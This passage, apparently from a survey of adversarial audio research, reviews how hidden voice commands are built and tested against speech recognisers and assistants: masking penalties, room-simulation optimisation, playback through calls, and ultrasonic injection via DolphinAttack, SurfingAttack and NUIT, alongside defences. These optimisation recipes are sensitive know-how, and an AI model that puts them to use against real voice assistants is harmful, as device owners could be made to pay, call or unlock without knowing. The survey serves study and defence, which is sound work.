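4. Combine these raised thresholds with the threshold of hearing in silence. The result is θ(k), the masking threshold in bin k.

They put the perturbation's power on the same scale, as p(k), and charged a penalty in each bin:

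penalty in bin k = max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

If the threshold is 45 dB, the penalty is 0 for a 38 dB perturbation and 5 for a 50 dB perturbation. Being 7 dB under the threshold in one bin does not offset being 5 dB over it in another, so the average penalty across these two bins is 2.5. The earlier limits on peak level treated a faint hiss in a pause the same as an equally strong noise under a loud vowel, although a person is much more likely to hear the hiss.

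The attack then minimises:

recogniser's loss on the target phrase + α · average masking penalty

Qin and colleagues had trouble minimising both terms from the start, so they first used much the same method as Carlini and Wagner to find a fairly quiet perturbation that worked. They then removed the peak limit and added the masking penalty. They raised α every 20 steps if the attack still worked and lowered it every 50 steps if the attack had failed.

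### Listening tests of masked attacks

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues had already used masking against Kaldi in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018). They scaled down each change according to how much room remained under the threshold in that bin, instead of adding a penalty. They also let the perturbation exceed the threshold by a set amount, and this allowance greatly affected the results. The table gives their results on speech after 500 steps, with the word error rate measured against the attacker's phrase.

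| Allowance above the threshold | Word error rate | Average audible excess |
|---|---|---|
| No masking limit | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

When the researchers set the attack to allow nothing above the threshold, it mostly failed within 500 steps. Some of the perturbation still ended up above the threshold, because a change in one bin also affects its neighbours. With up to 5,000 steps, they reached an exact match in at least 91 of 100 random pairings of recording and phrase at each setting. Timing the hidden words to suit sounds already in the recording cut the word error rate at the 20 dB setting from 64% to 36%.

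Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests, both over headphones in a soundproofed room. In the first, 22 people transcribed original and adversarial recordings. Their word error rate was 12.59% on the originals and 12.61% on the adversarial versions, so the perturbation had not made the speech harder to follow. Nobody recovered the hidden text, even from clips that contained only the perturbation. This is good evidence that people could not understand the command, but it doesn't show that the recordings sounded normal.

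The other test measured sound quality. Thirty people rated several versions of a recording from 0 to 100 while comparing them with the original, and the researchers kept the ratings of 27. Versions made with masking scored significantly higher than those made without it, but usually lower than the original. One recording of birdsong came close to the original, with ratings often above 80. Listeners could therefore usually hear some difference when they had the original to compare, though the researchers rightly point out that a victim would not have it.

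Qin and colleagues asked more directly whether people noticed anything. Three of the five authors worked at Google Brain, and the team attacked Lingvo, Google's research recogniser. The study is therefore an early case of a company's researchers attacking the company's own speech technology, although it does not show how the recogniser in a Google product would have responded. All 1,000 attacks produced the exact target sentence, whereas Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unmodified recordings without a mistake.

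For the listening tests, the researchers recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers, asked them to use headphones, and removed three who failed questions with obvious answers. Each worker did one of three tests, with 20 judgements in each.

| Question | Unmodified audio | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any background noise? (answered yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
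| Which of these two clips is the original? (chose correctly) | 50% expected by chance | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two clips identical? (answered yes) | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The question about background noise comes closest to a real attack, because the listener hears one clip and has nothing to compare it with. The difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant. That result alone would not prove that the perturbation was inaudible, and people who heard both versions picked the original more often than chance. The perturbation is better described as "hard to notice" than "imperceptible", but an attacker probably needs no more than that.

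The masked sounds worked only as audio files. In simulated rooms with echoes, their success rate was 0%. When Qin and colleagues optimised the sounds to survive such rooms as well, about half of the attacks succeeded, but 83% of listeners heard noise in them. Only 6% heard noise in the unmodified clips, down from 19% in the earlier test. The researchers attribute the drop to the obviously noisy clips that people heard alongside them, which makes rates from different listening tests hard to compare. The low noticeability and the resistance to echoes come from different sounds, so the two results should not be combined into one claim about a smart speaker. AudioHijack, Chen and colleagues' attack on audio-language models, instead blends its perturbation in so that it resembles reverberation.

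Some later studies measure sound quality instead. In *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), Mechanical Turk workers rated clips from 1 to 5 without knowing which were adversarial, and the study's own method beat three others by 1.35 to 1.75 points. Its audio therefore sounded better than the alternatives, but people might still have noticed something wrong. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) is more useful for judging what people notice, because its 25 participants, recruited from colleagues and friends, had to judge whether a clip was clean and, in other questions, transcribe what they heard.

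### Whether automatic scores can replace listeners

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so many researchers report automatic scores instead, such as the signal-to-noise ratio, PESQ and STOI. Engineers developed PESQ to assess telephone networks and codecs. It uses a model of human hearing to compare the altered speech with the original, and gives a score of up to about 4.5. STOI estimates how intelligible the speech remains, normally on a scale from 0 to 1.

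A high STOI means that people can still understand the original words, but it gives almost no evidence about whether they would notice an added hiss. *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports an STOI of 0.97 for about four hours of adversarial Polish speech, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 dB and a PESQ of 3.0. It acknowledges that people may faintly hear the noise in the pauses between words.

Signal-to-noise ratio has a different weakness, since it ignores masking. In Schönherr and colleagues' tests, the ratio averaged 21.8 dB when the noise could exceed the threshold by up to 20 dB, and 19.4 dB when it could not exceed it. Listeners rated the stricter setting slightly higher despite its worse ratio, although the difference in ratings was not significant.

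In 2022, *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* described the link between such scores and human hearing as unknown. Two newer studies have tested parts of that link, with quite different results.

In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips from 200 volunteers. They measured how closely each automatic score's ranking of the pairs matched the listeners' ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Signal-to-noise ratio reached 0.18. The best existing score reached 0.35, or 0.44 when listeners chose which of two altered clips was closer to the original. The researchers' own model, trained on psychoacoustic changes, reached 0.65.

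These figures may make signal-to-noise ratio look worse than it is for speech attacks. The alterations included changes of pitch and speed, which can make a sample-by-sample comparison misleading even when the music still sounds similar. They were also simulated rather than optimised to fool a speech recogniser. Liu and colleagues did not test PESQ or STOI, the two speech scores that attack papers often report.

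PESQ did much better in the other study, *Attacking UTMOS* (Huang and Toda, 2026), in which 14 people rated the quality of 80 speech clips, including originals, clips with random noise and adversarial clips. The correlation between PESQ and the ratings was 0.90 for individual clips and 0.96 for the averages of each type. The clips ranged from clean to badly degraded, which makes a high correlation easier to get. It is less clear that PESQ could distinguish a barely audible perturbation from an inaudible one. The listeners also rated only quality and did not say whether they had noticed an attack.

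Huang and Toda's results suggest caution about the PESQ of 3.0 in *TransferBreaker*. One set of their adversarial clips had an average PESQ of 3.2, and listeners rated it 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the originals. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different speech and different kinds of distortion, but a PESQ around 3 does little to show that people would hear nothing.

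Huang and Toda focused mainly on UTMOS, a neural network that predicts how people would rate speech. They could degrade speech severely while keeping its UTMOS score high. A manufacturer that screened adversarial sounds with such a network could therefore select sounds that score well but are obvious to people. On this evidence, PESQ is safer as a first filter, but neither study tested whether PESQ, STOI or signal-to-noise ratio predicts that someone will notice a hidden voice command. To find out whether people notice one, a tester still needs to play the sounds to listeners who don't have the original and ask whether anything seems odd.

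### Filtering out what people cannot hear

One objection to masked attacks is that if people cannot hear the perturbation, an assistant could discard everything below the masking threshold before recognising the speech. A good MP3 encoder already does something similar.

Schönherr and colleagues applied MP3 encoding to their own adversarial sounds. The encoding distorted the attacker's phrase, but the recogniser, Kaldi, did not recover the original words either. A user might avoid an unwanted purchase, but the assistant could still misunderstand the request. Kaldi had not been trained on MP3 audio, which may explain part of the failure. The researchers expected such training to push successful perturbations into the audible range without removing the underlying weakness.

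Work on audio-language models supports the same conclusion. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) builds perturbations that survive compression by placing them in the frequencies that a codec keeps. With the perturbations at full strength, the speech clips had a PESQ of about 1.7, which is poor. Halving the strength raised PESQ to about 2.6 but made the attack succeed less often. The paper argues from how codecs work that a perturbation with a PESQ near 4 would not survive, because it would lie in frequencies that the codec strips out. This claim was not measured, but it fits the measured trade-off between audio quality and attack success.

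Some simple treatments work less well. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) found that adding moderate white noise only partly smoothed out perturbations aimed at speech denoisers and did not restore the denoisers' normal performance. Filters that follow human hearing have stronger support. *Dompteur* (2021), a defence built on masking, forced attackers to use perturbations that listeners could hear. Such a filter can be worth having even if attackers get past it, because the user may then notice the attack.

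## Playing adversarial audio through loudspeakers and phone lines

Carlini and Wagner's adversarial sounds failed when played through a loudspeaker because they depend on exact sample values, which the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all change. A loudspeaker, for example, reproduces some frequencies more weakly than others and adds electronic noise.

Timing is also a problem, because a recogniser listening through a live microphone will almost never start its first frame at the sample the attacker assumed. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, a study from Fraunhofer AISEC, addresses this by shifting the audio by a random amount at each optimisation step, so that the attack cannot rely on one alignment.

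### How a room changes a sound

Suppose a loudspeaker plays one very short click. The microphone picks up the click itself, followed by weaker copies as the reflections arrive. This pattern is the room impulse response, h, for those two positions. A longer sound is a series of samples, and the room treats each one like a click of a different size. The microphone therefore receives the sum of all the samples and all their echoes, which is the convolution of the sound x with h:

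received(n) = sum over m of x(m) · h(n − m)

For example, suppose the direct sound arrives at full strength and a single echo arrives two samples later at half strength, so h is 1, 0, 0.5.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation played | 4 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Echo | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Perturbation received | 4 | −2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The attacker wanted the third sample to be 0, but it arrives as 2. Real echoes are longer and more numerous. A reflection that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 0.01 seconds late, which is 160 samples at 16,000 samples a second. Engineers summarise how long echoes last by the reverberation time, the time the sound level takes to fall by 60 dB, which can be more than half a second in an ordinary office or meeting room. Moving the loudspeaker or the microphone changes the impulse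 response, so an attacker can rarely know it in advance.

### Optimising for many rooms at once

Attackers borrowed a solution from image recognition. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *IMPERIO*, trace it to a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle. The turtle's makers had optimised it over many simulated views, and an audio attacker can use many simulated rooms in the same way. If f is the recogniser and t is a random transformation, such as echo, noise or a time shift, the attacker solves:

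minimise the average, over random t, of loss(f(t(x + δ)), target phrase) + c · ‖δ‖

Nobody can compute the average over every possible room, so the program draws samples. Imperio, the attack that Schönherr and colleagues built against Kaldi, works as follows:

1. Draw a random box-shaped room, 2 to 15 metres long and wide and 2 to 5 metres high, with a reverberation time of up to one second. Place a loudspeaker and a microphone in it at random.
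2. Compute the impulse response for that room and convolve the current sound with it.
3. Run the recogniser on the result and adjust the original sound by gradient descent, for ten steps.
4. Draw a new room and repeat, up to 2,000 times. Stop early if the sound already works in a separate test room.

The attacker can compute gradients through the convolution because raising played sample m by one unit changes received sample n by exactly h(n − m). The researchers could therefore model the room as an extra first layer of the recogniser. A ten-second sound took about 80 minutes to build when they kept the first 512 samples of each impulse response, and four times as long when they kept 8,192.

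Optimising over simulated rooms makes a sound more robust because adjustments that help in one room but do equal harm in another bring no average gain, so the adjustments that remain help in most rooms. It usually makes the sound louder too, because the attacker can no longer rely on details that only one room preserves. Suppose a perturbation has to raise the target phrase's score by one unit. It raises the score by exactly that much when played as a file, but by only 0.6 in one room and 0.4 in another. If the effect grows in proportion to the amplitude, the attacker needs 2.5 times the amplitude to succeed in both rooms, which is 8 dB more. The Fraunhofer researchers measured a similar increase. Their signal-to-noise ratio fell from 22.7 dB for sounds optimised as files to 15.6 dB for sounds optimised over simulated rooms, so the perturbation had about five times the power.

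*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* showed that simulating rooms allows a quieter perturbation than adding noise without simulating them. Yakura and Sakuma used three techniques against DeepSpeech. They confined the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, which loudspeakers and microphones reproduce with less distortion. They simulated rooms by convolving the sound with 615 impulse responses that other researchers had measured in real places, and they added random noise. No single technique produced a sound that worked through the air. Combining the frequency limit with noise did, but the signal-to-noise ratio was about −4 dB, so the perturbation was stronger than the music meant to hide it. Adding the impulse responses raised the ratio to 9.3 dB for one piece of music and 11.8 dB for the other.

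### Imperio in real rooms

Schönherr and colleagues first tested Imperio in a laboratory with adjustable acoustics, with the loudspeaker about three metres from the microphone. They built 20 sounds for each setting, discarded any whose peaks exceeded what the audio format could represent, and played the rest five times each. The table gives the word error rate measured against the attacker's phrase, so a lower rate is better for the attacker. The brackets show how many of the 20 sounds Kaldi could transcribe exactly as the attacker wanted.

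| Reverberation time of the room | 512 samples simulated | 1,024 samples simulated | 8,192 samples simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 seconds | 42.2% (5) | 34.9% (5) | 33.3% (2) |
| 0.51 seconds | 68.9% (1) | 56.4% (2) | 42.0% (2) |
| 0.65 seconds | 91.6% (0) | 88.0% (0) | 68.7% (2) |

Simulating longer echoes led the recognizer to transcribe more of the attacker's words, especially in the most reverberant setting. It also made the perturbation stronger, with the average signal-to-noise ratio over short segments falling from 7.6 to 3.2 dB. But the number of exact matches stayed low throughout. This matters because a phone that transcribes "open the door" as "open the", an error rate of 33%, will probably do nothing.

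With 512 simulated samples and the shortest reverberation time, the error rate was 42.2% for sounds hidden in speech, 61.1% in music and 71.7% in birdsong. Masking the perturbation raised the error rate for speech to between 63% and 70%, and only 2 of the 60 masked sounds gave an exact match. The error rate generally rose as the researchers moved the microphone from one metre to six metres away, though for unmasked sounds it fell again at the longer distances.

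They also tested the attack in three other rooms, first with a clear path between loudspeaker and microphone and then with a blocked one. To block the path, they put the loudspeaker under a table in the lecture and meeting rooms, and outside the open door of the office.

| Room | Clear path | Blocked path |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture room, 77 m² | 40.0% (2 of 20) | 71.3% (0 of 20) |
| Meeting room, 38 m² | 55.3% (1 of 20) | 62.0% (0 of 20) |
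| Office, 31 m² | 74.0% (1 of 20) | 82.7% (1 of 20) |

Blocking the path raised the error rate in every room. This is clear from the paper's figures, although the opposite appears in its text. The lecture room had the lowest error rate with a clear path despite having the longest reverberation time of the three, so reverberation time alone does not predict whether an attack will work.

Schönherr and colleagues argue that a low success rate does not prevent an attack, since an attacker can build many sounds and use the best one. This is reasonable if the attacker can identify the best sound beforehand. The published counts do not show whether the same sounds worked in different rooms. If different sounds worked in each room, one that the attacker chose by testing at home might fail in the victim's home. One sound worked when played from outside the office door, which shows that the loudspeaker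 need not be in the same room as the device.

The researchers also tried tailoring the attack to the laboratory. They simulated only rooms of roughly its size and reverberation time, and used an impulse response measured there to decide when a sound was ready. The error rate for speech rose from 42.2% to 65.0%, although they had expected the tailoring to help. They conclude that the generic attack "clearly outperforms" the tailored one. It did have a lower average error, but each version produced six exact matches out of 60 across speech, music and birdsong. Tailoring apparently didn't help much, though it is less clear that it made the attack worse.

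### Other playback tests

Three more studies tested whether adversarial audio played over the air would be transcribed as a chosen phrase. Their headline results range from complete failure to complete success, largely because they counted different things.

| Study | Recogniser | Main distance | Signal-to-noise ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CommanderSong* (2018) | Kaldi | 1.5 m | 1.3 to 1.7 dB | 60% to 96% success, apparently counted by word |
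| Yakura and Sakuma (2018) | DeepSpeech | 0.5 m | 0.2 to 13.4 dB | 10 of 10 plays for each of six selected sounds |
| Schönherr and colleagues (2020) | Kaldi | 3 m | 3.2 to 7.7 dB, averaged over segments | 0 to 5 exact matches per 20 sounds |
| *An Integrated Algorithm* (2023) | A SpeechBrain model | 0.5 m | 15.6 dB without masking, 3.6 dB with it | No exact matches before tuning to the room |

*CommanderSong*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, hid commands in pop songs. The researchers first recorded the noise of their own loudspeaker and microphone and optimised against that, but the resulting sounds might have worked only on those devices, so they switched to random noise. They did not simulate room acoustics. They knew of no commercial device that ran Kaldi, so they recorded the songs on an iPhone 6S and passed the recordings to the recogniser. A small JBL loudspeaker gave the best results,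 with success rates of 90% for a credit-card payment command and 96% for a phone call command. The rates for a laptop were 82% and 60%.

These percentages may not be the share of attempts that succeeded. When the researchers tested files, they defined success as the share of the command's words that Kaldi got right. If they used the same definition for playback, 90% on the ten-word payment command means about one wrong word each time, not nine successful payments in ten attempts. The signal-to-noise ratio was about 14 dB lower for each command than in the file versions, so the perturbation had more than 20 times as much power relative to the song, though the researchers describe it as "slightly bigger". About 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal in the played versions, but none could identify the command. The researchers also found that the more noise they allowed for in the optimisation,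 the more the result resembled the spoken command. Making the audio robust to playback therefore makes the command harder to hide, because the perturbation becomes both louder and more like speech.

Yakura and Sakuma's perfect scores come from a different kind of selection. For each combination of music and phrase, they played 500 intermediate versions of the sound ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest version that worked every time. A sound that works 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of working ten times in a row, so a search through hundreds of versions can turn up some perfect scores by luck. They also chose the sounds in the same room for which they reported results. The same six sounds still worked ten times out of ten when the researchers broadcast them by FM radio to a portable set in that room. Depending on the clip, between 32% and 56% of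 listeners heard something abnormal.

The Fraunhofer study is the clearest evidence of the risk of relying on simulation. The researchers used a neural network to generate new impulse responses at every step, and tested target phrases of four to nine words. In simulated rooms, the average word error rate against the target was 36.5%, or 26.4% with masking. In a real office, half a metre from the loudspeaker, every version of the attack had an error rate between 94% and 100%, with or without room training. The recogniser transcribed single words from the target phrase more often after room training, but never the whole phrase. At three metres, the room-trained attack had an error rate of 99%.

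Better simulation did not close this gap. For the phrase "please open the door", attacks optimised on a fixed pool of 128 impulse responses succeeded in about 47% of simulated trials, while attacks that used new ones at each step succeeded in 86%. Neither kind of attack succeeded in the office. The researchers suspect that their simulation left out something important, perhaps the characteristics of the loudspeaker and the microphone. A company that tests only in simulated rooms could therefore greatly overestimate the danger from a particular sound, or miss one that happens to work well with its own microphone.

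Knowing the room helped in this case, which contradicts the Imperio result. When the Fraunhofer team narrowed the simulated reverberation time to between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds, the error rate fell to 74.8% and 8.4% of plays succeeded. Two of the 50 recordings worked every time. The reason for the contradiction is unclear because the studies used different recognisers and equipment, and the Fraunhofer team chose the best range by trying several in the room itself.

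Real playback gives a tester evidence that neither files nor simulations can provide, but these tests cover only a few situations. Yakura and Sakuma used one room, and *CommanderSong*'s main test used another. The phrases were mostly short, and the loudspeaker and microphone stayed still during each play, whereas someone carrying a phone changes the impulse response with every step. All four studies also predate the spread of audio-language models, and none tested Whisper. The attacks on Whisper described earlier used files, so they don't show whether it would make the same mistakes in a room. The 2026 attack on wav2vec, another newer recogniser, did work through the air.

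### Music that stops Alexa from waking

An attacker who only wants to disable an assistant has an easier task. In *Adversarial Music*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) tried to keep an Amazon Echo from detecting its wake word. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, had played several earlier adversarial sounds to Alexa and Siri, but both still transcribed the speech correctly. They chose the wake-word detector because it must be small enough to run on the device and because Amazon updates it much less often than the recogniser on its servers.

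Li and colleagues could not see inside Amazon's wake-word detector, so they built an imitation from the design that Amazon's researchers had published. They trained it on public speech collections and a small set of wake-word recordings. On 100 recordings of "Alexa" from ten people, it performed similarly to a real Echo. They then computed their attack on the imitation and hoped it would also work on the real Echo.

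The attack sounds like a guitar. A synthesiser imitates a plucked string by repeatedly averaging neighbouring samples of a short burst of noise, so that each note decays naturally. Gradient descent adjusts the pitch and volume of each note, but not its length, until the detector misses the wake word. Because the attacker can only produce sounds that resemble music, the attack can avoid suspicion without being quiet. The optimisation also includes simulated rooms and a masking penalty like the one Qin and colleagues used.

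The researchers measured the result with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of activations that were genuine) with recall (the share of genuine calls that the device noticed):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The adversarial music cut the score from 93.4% to 11.0% on the imitation and from 92.5% to 11.0% on the real Echo. If the Echo never woke by mistake, it went from detecting about 86 of every 100 wake words to about 6. Loud music of any kind can drown out a voice, but ordinary music at the same sound level disabled Alexa less effectively.

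This is good evidence that an outsider can attack a real product using an imitation of it, at least when the manufacturer has published the design. It is weaker evidence about hidden commands, because making a detector miss one word is much easier than making a recogniser output a whole sentence. The owner of an Echo that stops responding will also soon notice that something is wrong. Li and colleagues point to distraction while driving as a more serious possibility.

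### Sending the sound through a call

An attacker in a video meeting can reach a voice assistant in another city by playing a sound into the call. The victim's computer plays the sound aloud, and a smart speaker on the desk picks it up. The sound must still work after passing through the call software and then the room. Liu, Yu and colleagues studied this route for Zoom, Microsoft Teams, Skype, Webex and Google Meet in *When Evil Calls* (2022).

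In tests, call software altered sound in three main ways. Compression discarded details to save bandwidth. Filters and noise suppression weakened the lowest and highest frequencies, and Skype also cut sharply into the range between 1,800 and 2,000 Hz. Lost and delayed packets added changes that varied from one play to the next. On a good connection the quality was steady, so an attacker could prepare a sound in advance. Quality fell markedly when bandwidth dropped below about 500 kilobits a second, delay exceeded 220 milliseconds or packet loss rose above a few per cent.

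The researchers tried eight earlier attack methods on a recogniser that received its audio through a Zoom call, building ten sounds with each method. Six methods failed with all ten sounds, including those from *CommanderSong*, *Devil's Whisper* (an attack on commercial devices), and Yakura and Sakuma. Another method succeeded once. The only method that worked all ten times started with a clearly recognisable command and gradually disguised it.

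Liu and colleagues also started by mixing a spoken command into an everyday noise such as a siren or a passing aeroplane. They then made small random changes and recorded which ones left the transcript intact, which let them estimate the gradient without access to the model. They limited the changes to frequencies that calls transmit, and built each sound with at most 1,500 queries to a cloud speech service. All ten sounds succeeded in every combination of call software and transcription service (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM) when the audio went straight from the call to the service.

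They then played the sounds from a loudspeaker about half a metre from three assistants. The table gives the range across the five call programs, with ten sounds for each.

| Assistant | Worked on the first play | Worked within three plays |
|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant on an iPhone | 4 to 9 | 5 to 10 |
| Microsoft Cortana on a laptop | 6 to 10 | 9 to 10 |
| Amazon Echo | 7 to 8 | 10 |

The weakest result was for Google Assistant over Teams. The researchers suspect that the assistant ignored the aeroplane noise because it did not recognise it as speech. Fewer sounds worked at greater distances. Over Zoom, 7 to 10 of the ten sounds worked on Google Assistant at the first attempt at half a metre, depending on the room and loudspeaker, but only 3 to 6 did at 1.5 metres. A poor connection also reduced success. With 0.4 megabits a second, a 320-millisecond delay and 6% packet loss, only three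 of ten sounds worked on Cortana at the first attempt. The researchers could compensate by training a neural network to imitate the bad connection and using it to build new sounds, though they reported only two such sounds.

These results apply only when nobody is talking. Call software highlights whoever is speaking, so an attacker who wants to stay anonymous must play the sound more quietly than that person is talking. When the sounds were played this quietly over a recorded talk in the meeting, only one of ten worked on the first play. The result was the same when a person was talking or a television was on in the victim's room. All ten worked within ten plays. If the attacker could predict what the speaker would say, such as "good morning", and included it in the optimisation, nine of ten worked within three plays.

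Repetition gives the people in the meeting more chances to become suspicious. Liu and colleagues suggest noises that repeat naturally, such as a crying baby, but these may hide a command less well than a steady siren. In their survey of 95 people, at most 1% could identify the command even after several listens, but 48% reported that somebody was talking in the background of the clip built for Skype. About 62% of the participants were not native English speakers, so a meeting of native speakers might understand more.

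## Attacks on microphones and devices rather than on the model

Most of the attacks described so far depend on a recogniser making a mistake, but some exploit the microphone or the device instead. A microphone can turn ultrasound or a beam of light into an electrical signal that closely resembles a spoken command, which the recogniser then transcribes correctly. Another attack used ordinary speech and relied on an Amazon Echo obeying commands from its own loudspeaker.

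### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

A phone's low-pass filter should keep ultrasound from reaching the recogniser. But the microphone and amplifier come before the filter, and these parts are not perfectly linear. In a linear part, a tone comes out at the same frequency at which it went in. Zhang and colleagues approximate a real microphone by adding a squared term:

output = a · s + b · s²

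Here s is the incoming sound, a is the normal gain, and b describes the non-linearity. Suppose s is an ultrasonic tone of frequency f whose strength rises and falls with the waveform m of a spoken command, much as in AM radio:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

Since cos²x = ½ + ½ cos 2x, the squared term becomes:

b · s² = (b/2) · (1 + m)² + (b/2) · (1 + m)² · cos(4πft)

The second part lies around twice the ultrasonic frequency, so the filter removes it along with a · s. The first part no longer contains the ultrasonic tone. Multiplied out, it is:

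b/2 + b · m + (b/2) · m²

The constant b/2 makes no sound. The middle term, b · m, is a copy of the spoken command at its original, audible frequencies, and the last term is distortion. For example, if m is a 2 kHz tone at full strength and f is 30 kHz, the microphone produces the following:

| Frequency | Comes from | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 28, 30 and 32 kHz | a · s | Gone |
| 56 to 64 kHz | b · s² | Gone |
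| 2 kHz | b · s² | Remains, with amplitude b |
| 4 kHz | b · s² | Remains, with amplitude b/4 |

Nobody in the room hears the 2 kHz tone, because it first appears inside the device. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the effect on two common types of microphone. They also measured how much ordinary and ultrasonic playback distorted the spectral features of the word "Hey". Ordinary playback scored 3.1 and ultrasonic playback scored 7.6, which is noticeably worse but still below 8, the level under which recognisers can usually cope.

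The squared term is normally weak, so the ultrasound has to be strong. In these tests it measured 125 dB at 10 cm.

### DolphinAttack on real products

Zhang and colleagues tested DolphinAttack on 16 device models, including phones, computers and smart speakers, that ran seven speech-recognition systems between them. They counted a command as successful only if the device got every word right. The table shows the greatest distances at which the attack worked on some of the devices. The researchers woke the assistant by hand before the tests in the middle column.

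| Device | Command | Wake word |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | 10 cm | Not applicable |
| iPhone 6s | 4 cm | 12 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Failed | 2 cm |

All the iPhones ran Siri, so most of the variation between them probably comes from their microphones and circuits. Two iPhone SEs gave similar results, so an attacker could practise on a purchased phone of the same model as the target's. In the paper's results, the iPhone 6 Plus did not interpret the commands correctly, although the paper states that every device it tested did.

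Background noise also limited the attack. With office noise, an Apple Watch recognised both "Hey Siri" and "turn on airplane mode" every time. With street noise, it recognised "Hey Siri" 90% of the time but the longer command only 30%.

An attacker cannot extend the range just by raising the power. As Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues explain in *Light Commands* (2020), the attacker's loudspeaker is non-linear, like the device's microphone, so at high power the loudspeaker itself produces an audible copy of the command. An earlier team spread the signal over 61 loudspeakers to reduce this leakage and reached a range of 7.62 metres.

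Siri's speaker check gave only partial protection. Zhang and colleagues trained an iPhone 4s on one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others, 35 of which woke it. Once awake, the phone accepted the test command in all 89 voices.

### Repairs for the ultrasonic route

The most direct solution is a microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound. The iPhone 6 Plus's resistance suggests this is possible in a mass-market phone, though Zhang and colleagues do not establish which part of its design was responsible. Existing products are harder to fix. *MetaGuardian* (2025) notes that modifying commercial microphones and adding external filters are both difficult in practice, and instead proposes acoustic metamaterials, whose physical structure controls how sound passes through them.

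A filter must come before the component that causes the unwanted mixing. *MetaGuardian* attributes the mixing to the amplifier and suggests filtering before it, but Zhang and colleagues measured the signal before the separate preamplifier and already found the audible copy there. With that microphone, a filter between the microphone and the preamplifier would have come too late. An ordinary software filter also comes too late, because the command it receives is already in the same frequency range as real speech.

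Zhang and colleagues suggest two other repairs. A circuit placed before the low-pass filter could detect the modulated ultrasound, extract the command from it and subtract that command from the recording. Alternatively, software could look for traces of the conversion, which the equation shows should exist. Genuine speech reaches the microphone as m and comes out as a · m + b · m². The distortion, b · m², is small because b is much smaller than a. In the ultrasonic attack, both the speech and the distortion depend on b, so the distortion is much larger relative to the speech.

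To test this idea, the researchers trained a simple classifier on ten recordings of "Hey Siri" and tried it on 14 others. It classified all 14 correctly, seven of them genuine and seven of them attacks. This is only weak evidence, because a detector that catches 65% of attacks would still catch all seven about once in twenty tests. Both sets of recordings also contained the same phrase in synthetic voices.

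EarArray, a later detector, compares sound levels across a device's microphones. Ultrasound fades faster than audible sound as it travels, so its level differs more from one microphone to another. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) reports that EarArray detected inaudible commands with 99% accuracy. This approach doesn't depend on what the command sounds like, but it needs more than one microphone.

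### Through a table or from an ordinary loudspeaker

DolphinAttack travels through the air, where a person or a wall can block it. In *SurfingAttack* (2020), Yan, Liu and colleagues instead sent ultrasound through the table a phone was lying on. The attacker could also listen to the assistant's replies, and so could have the phone read out a passcode sent by text message or hold a phone call in the owner's name.

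Scientific American's *Ultrasonic Attack Device Hacks Phones through Solid Objects* reports success on 17 popular phone models from makers including Apple, Google, Samsung and Huawei, though 17 may be the number tested rather than the number successfully attacked. Schneier (2020), in *Hacking Voice Assistants with Ultrasonic Waves*, gives the distance as only 43 cm but considers a device hidden under a table more plausible than earlier methods. Fortuna (2020), in *SurfingAttack*, a blog post about the paper, relays two fixes: a microphone layout that damps ultrasonic vibrations in the phone's body, and a soft layer between phone and table. The soft layer is cheap, but it protects only people who know about the attack and use one.

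Unlike the attacks described so far in this section, NUIT (near-ultrasound inaudible trojan) does not need special equipment near the victim. Zhang and colleagues had expected carriers below 20 kHz to fail because the phone's filter would leave them in the recording, and had avoided the range just below 20 kHz because children can hear it. In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* (2023), Xia, Chen and Xu used 16 to 20 kHz, which ordinary loudspeakers can play, so an attacker can deliver the command over the internet as a sound clip. The clip can attack the assistant on the device that plays it or on another device nearby. UTSA's *Researchers reveal inaudible cyber-attacks on voice assistant devices* lists Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana among the assistants at risk.

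The public register of security vulnerabilities lists a related flaw as CVE-2023-33248. According to stack.watch's *Amazon Echo Dot Voice Cmd Injection via 16-22 kHz Audio* (2023), it affects one version of the Alexa software on second- and third-generation Echo Dots. The description does not mention NUIT, but the frequency range largely overlaps with NUIT's, and both date from 2023. It gives the success rate only as a "substantial fraction" of commands.

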